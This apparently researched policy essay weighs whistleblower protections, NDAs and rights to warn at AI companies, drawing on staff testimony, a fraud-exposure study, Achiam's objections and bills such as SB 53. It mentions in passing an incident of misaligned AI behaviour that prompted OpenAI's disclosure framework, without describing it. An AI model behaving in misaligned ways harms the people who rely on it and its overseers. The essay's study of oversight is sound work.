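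Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI, and two people who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could wipe out humanity (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Two months later, more than two dozen people talked to Mills.

These examples show that staff can express alarm about AI in general, often under their own names, but not that they can safely reveal what their own employer is doing. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no confidential facts and criticises no particular company. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so an engineer at one of their companies who signed it was agreeing with a senior leader there.

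Mills's article is stronger counter-evidence, because her sources described internal tests. Some also said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. But the sources spoke anonymously, and the article does not name the models, give test results or say when the tests took place. People who fear being identified have to leave out details that would identify them, and a regulator would often need those details to check the story. Restrictions can therefore make warnings vaguer even when they fail to stop them.

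Better evidence that NDAs silence people comes from outside the AI industry. After some US states limited NDAs, workers there wrote more negative reviews of their employers and mentioned harassment more often. No comparable study exists for AI companies, so former employees' accounts of their own silence are useful.

Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, signed OpenAI's exit agreement. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, she said financial penalties had never affected her decisions, but she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that companies would trust METR with confidential information. She thought the main things discouraging safety-related criticism of AI companies were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people's careers and research, and many researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

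If she is right, public rules would solve only part of the problem. A law can make an NDA unenforceable against someone who reports a danger, and it can forbid the company to fire them. But it can't easily stop the company from becoming slightly less keen to work with a critic, and it can't make researchers want to campaign.

A restriction can also keep former employees quiet after the company drops it. Jeremy Schlatter, another former OpenAI employee, received an email releasing him from his non-disparagement clause, then noticed that he was still barred from mentioning that the agreement had existed. He asked OpenAI for permission to talk about it and kept quiet until he received it. He thought he might have been unusually cautious, but someone worried about being sued would have had good reason to do the same.

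### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known evidence that insiders reveal what official watchdogs miss comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, journalists 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

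The accord relies on auditors, but employees at the companies in the study exposed as many frauds as outside auditors and the SEC combined. The auditors had legal duties and access to the accounts, and the SEC had subpoena powers.

The study also found that the law can affect how often employees come forward. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees the researchers could name, 82% said that after coming forward they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

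There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to AI. They cover only frauds that someone exposed, so nobody knows how many others employees kept quiet about. Fraud is also illegal, and most people agree about what should happen once it is revealed. They might not agree about how to respond to a test suggesting that a model has a small chance of helping to kill thousands of people. Even if the percentages did apply, employees exposed fewer than one in five of the known frauds, so a government that relied mainly on them would miss most problems.

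### What insider warnings did in Congress

Warnings from AI company staff have attracted legislators' attention. Grassley cited the Right to Warn letter when he questioned OpenAI about its NDAs in 2024, and he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year. AIWI thinks the episode also influenced the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 and in a Michigan bill. So the most visible result of these warnings was a set of proposals to protect people who give them. These proposals are useful, but they don't show that legislators made better decisions about AI itself.

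Coxon's resignation prompted dozens of members of Congress to call for urgent action within days. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that the response was broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and included legislators who rarely take a forceful part in AI debates. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI.

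It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Senator Ted Cruz talked that week about a bill on catastrophic risks he was writing with two colleagues, but one of them, John Thune, had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". House leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election.

The warning may even have put off some legislators. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Legislators can't do much with an alarming forecast when other experts make less alarming ones. Coxon's warning was mainly a judgement about where AI was heading, so it is a poor test of what would happen if staff could give the government specific facts.

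Whether warnings improve decisions depends heavily on how many of them are false alarms. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 new models, 10 of which are dangerous. Delaying a model costs $1 billion, and releasing a dangerous one causes $5 billion of harm on average. If the regulator can't tell which models are dangerous, it should release them all and accept $50 billion of harm, because delaying them all would cost $100 billion.

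Suppose staff warn about 8 of the 10 dangerous models and mistakenly warn about 9 of the 90 safe ones. Delaying those 17 models costs $17 billion, and the two dangerous models that nobody warned about cause $10 billion of harm. The total is $27 billion, a large improvement. But if staff warned about 45 of the safe models, the regulator would have to delay 53 models, at a cost of $53 billion, to prevent $40 billion of harm, and would do better to ignore the warnings. A rule that encourages specific reports with evidence is therefore worth much more than one that only encourages people to speak.

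A disclosure can also improve a company's decisions without any action from legislators. Twelve days after Reuters reported the German wiki incident, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Outside researchers deserve most of the credit, though insiders also helped Reuters. OpenAI might have published something similar eventually anyway.

Better-informed governments do not always make safer decisions. An official who learns in confidence that a model is extremely good at breaking into computers might want to use it against other countries instead of restraining it. This serious risk would be reduced if staff could also report to a body with different interests, such as a congressional committee. Companies already brief governments about their models when they choose to, so keeping employees silent would not stop officials from learning about a useful weapon and would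 mainly hide what the company prefers not to disclose.

### Joshua Achiam's reply

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made the sharpest criticism of the Right to Warn letter in a June 2024 reply, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but he thought the signatories were asking for a policy that would "in effect give safety staff carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement, which he called "obviously crazy".

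Achiam had two main objections. The first was that confidential information from frontier AI companies can be dangerous whatever the motives of the person who reveals it. The second was about trust. He said that company leaders had allowed, and even supported, years of public discussion by staff about whether AI might kill everyone, and that the one thing staff had to do in return was keep confidential information confidential. If safety staff claimed a right to disclose it, he expected product teams to stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. He thought a narrower request to discuss risks without confidential material would have been enough.

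Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed about the meetings. She said colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her account is a good answer to the fear that people who raise objections won't be invited. Because she was talking about objections made inside the company, it is a weaker answer to the fear that colleagues will exclude someone who might later describe the meeting to a journalist.

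"Carte blanche" is also an exaggeration, because the fourth principle applies only to information about risks, and only after other processes have failed or where no adequate process exists. But employees would often have to judge whether those conditions applied, and Achiam was right that they might judge badly. For example, an employee who sincerely thinks the whole industry is reckless may conclude that every process has failed.

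Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought that the fourth went too far and that no company could credibly promise to keep it. He preferred an honour system in which someone who sees a terrible danger breaks the rules to reveal it and accepts the consequences. He also thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue such people or blacklist them from the industry.

The honour system would discourage frivolous leaks. However, it relies on people who can afford to lose their jobs, and the employee who finds the problem may need the job to keep their visa. It also penalises employees equally whether their warning proves right or wrong.

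Limiting who receives a disclosure answers Achiam's first objection better than his second. A confidential report to a government agency doesn't give terrorists instructions for making a weapon unless someone steals or leaks it. Companies have also trusted some outsiders with their secrets. Anthropic, for example, has given a METR team access to its internal tools. But a product manager may fear an investigation as much as a newspaper story, and could respond to either by holding smaller meetings.

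SB 53 can make this worse because it gives its special protection only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks. A manager who wants to avoid a protected report therefore has a reason to exclude those employees from relevant discussions. If everyone at the company had the same right to report, excluding the safety team would do much less to prevent a report.

### Channels inside the company

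People who accept most of the argument still disagree about who should hear employees' concerns. The mildest remedy is to rely on channels that the companies run themselves. OpenAI gave this answer in June 2024, when its spokesperson responded to the letter by citing the company's anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. The advantage is that people inside the company understand the technology, can fix a problem the same day and don't have to share secrets with outsiders.

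This remedy works well when managers have made an honest mistake, but not when an employee finds that the company has broken a safety commitment. Hilton, one of the letter's signatories, said such an employee has "no one to turn to but the company itself". A public rule could improve internal reporting channels, for instance by requiring companies to send every report to the board, but the directors would still be judging their own company.

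### Protected reports to regulators

Bullock and Arnold prefer a law that protects confidential reports to the government. They call information the "lifeblood of good governance" and stress that such a law would require little of companies. A company would only have to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report wrongdoing or danger. It would not have to get a licence, run any particular test or delay a product.

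Whistleblower protection appeals to some people who oppose heavier regulation. Bullock and Arnold report that the policy writer Dean Ball and Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, both reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as SB 53. They describe both men as innovation-focused and libertarian-minded. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led an effort in Congress to override state AI laws, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the House with Lieu.

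Their position is consistent, because someone who thinks legislators understand AI too poorly to write detailed rules has good reason to want them to understand it better first. Confidential reports might also show that a risk is smaller than campaigners claim, and the government could then leave companies alone. An opponent of regulation could still worry that a steady supply of alarming reports would create demand for stricter rules, but that would be a poor reason to keep accurate reports from the government.

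A more practical difficulty is that protecting whistleblowers achieves little unless someone can understand their reports and will act on them. A state attorney general may have no one who can tell whether a flawed bioweapons test matters. The federal government may also be unwilling to act while the president wants AI companies to police themselves.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that legislators should act now because the equivalent protections in finance came too late. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, legislators saw how companies kept insiders quiet only after a disaster. According to Sayidali and colleagues, they have already seen how AI companies do this.

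### A right to warn the public

Supporters of a right to warn the public think regulators shouldn't be the only outsiders who hear about a danger. In his Senate testimony, Saunders argued that when a technology could endanger everyone, scientists and ordinary people should have a say in how its developer limits the danger. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the letter's signatories for free, compared the right to warn to fire alarms in schools.

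The right covers two kinds of speech. The first and third principles would let staff publicly criticise a company's approach to safety without revealing trade secrets. This would do companies very little harm beyond embarrassment, and even Achiam thought people should be able to discuss risk without using confidential material. The fourth principle covers confidential information, which companies cannot make secret again once it is public.

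The best argument for the fourth principle is that regulators can fail too. They may lack expertise, depend on the company for advice, or answer to politicians who want the industry left alone. If staff had no protected way to take a concern beyond the regulator, an agency could suppress a warning by doing nothing. The possibility that the warning will eventually become public gives both the company and the agency a reason to address it.

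Someone then has to decide when the other processes have failed. If the company decides, it can defeat the right by always saying that it is still looking into the matter. If each employee decides, Achiam's objection applies. A fixed deadline would be clearer. Except in emergencies, the EU's Whistleblower Directive gives authorities about three months to act. That is a long time when a company plans to release a model next week, so a rule for AI companies would probably need a much faster first response. The rule could also require staff who go public to leave out any technical detail that the warning doesn't need.
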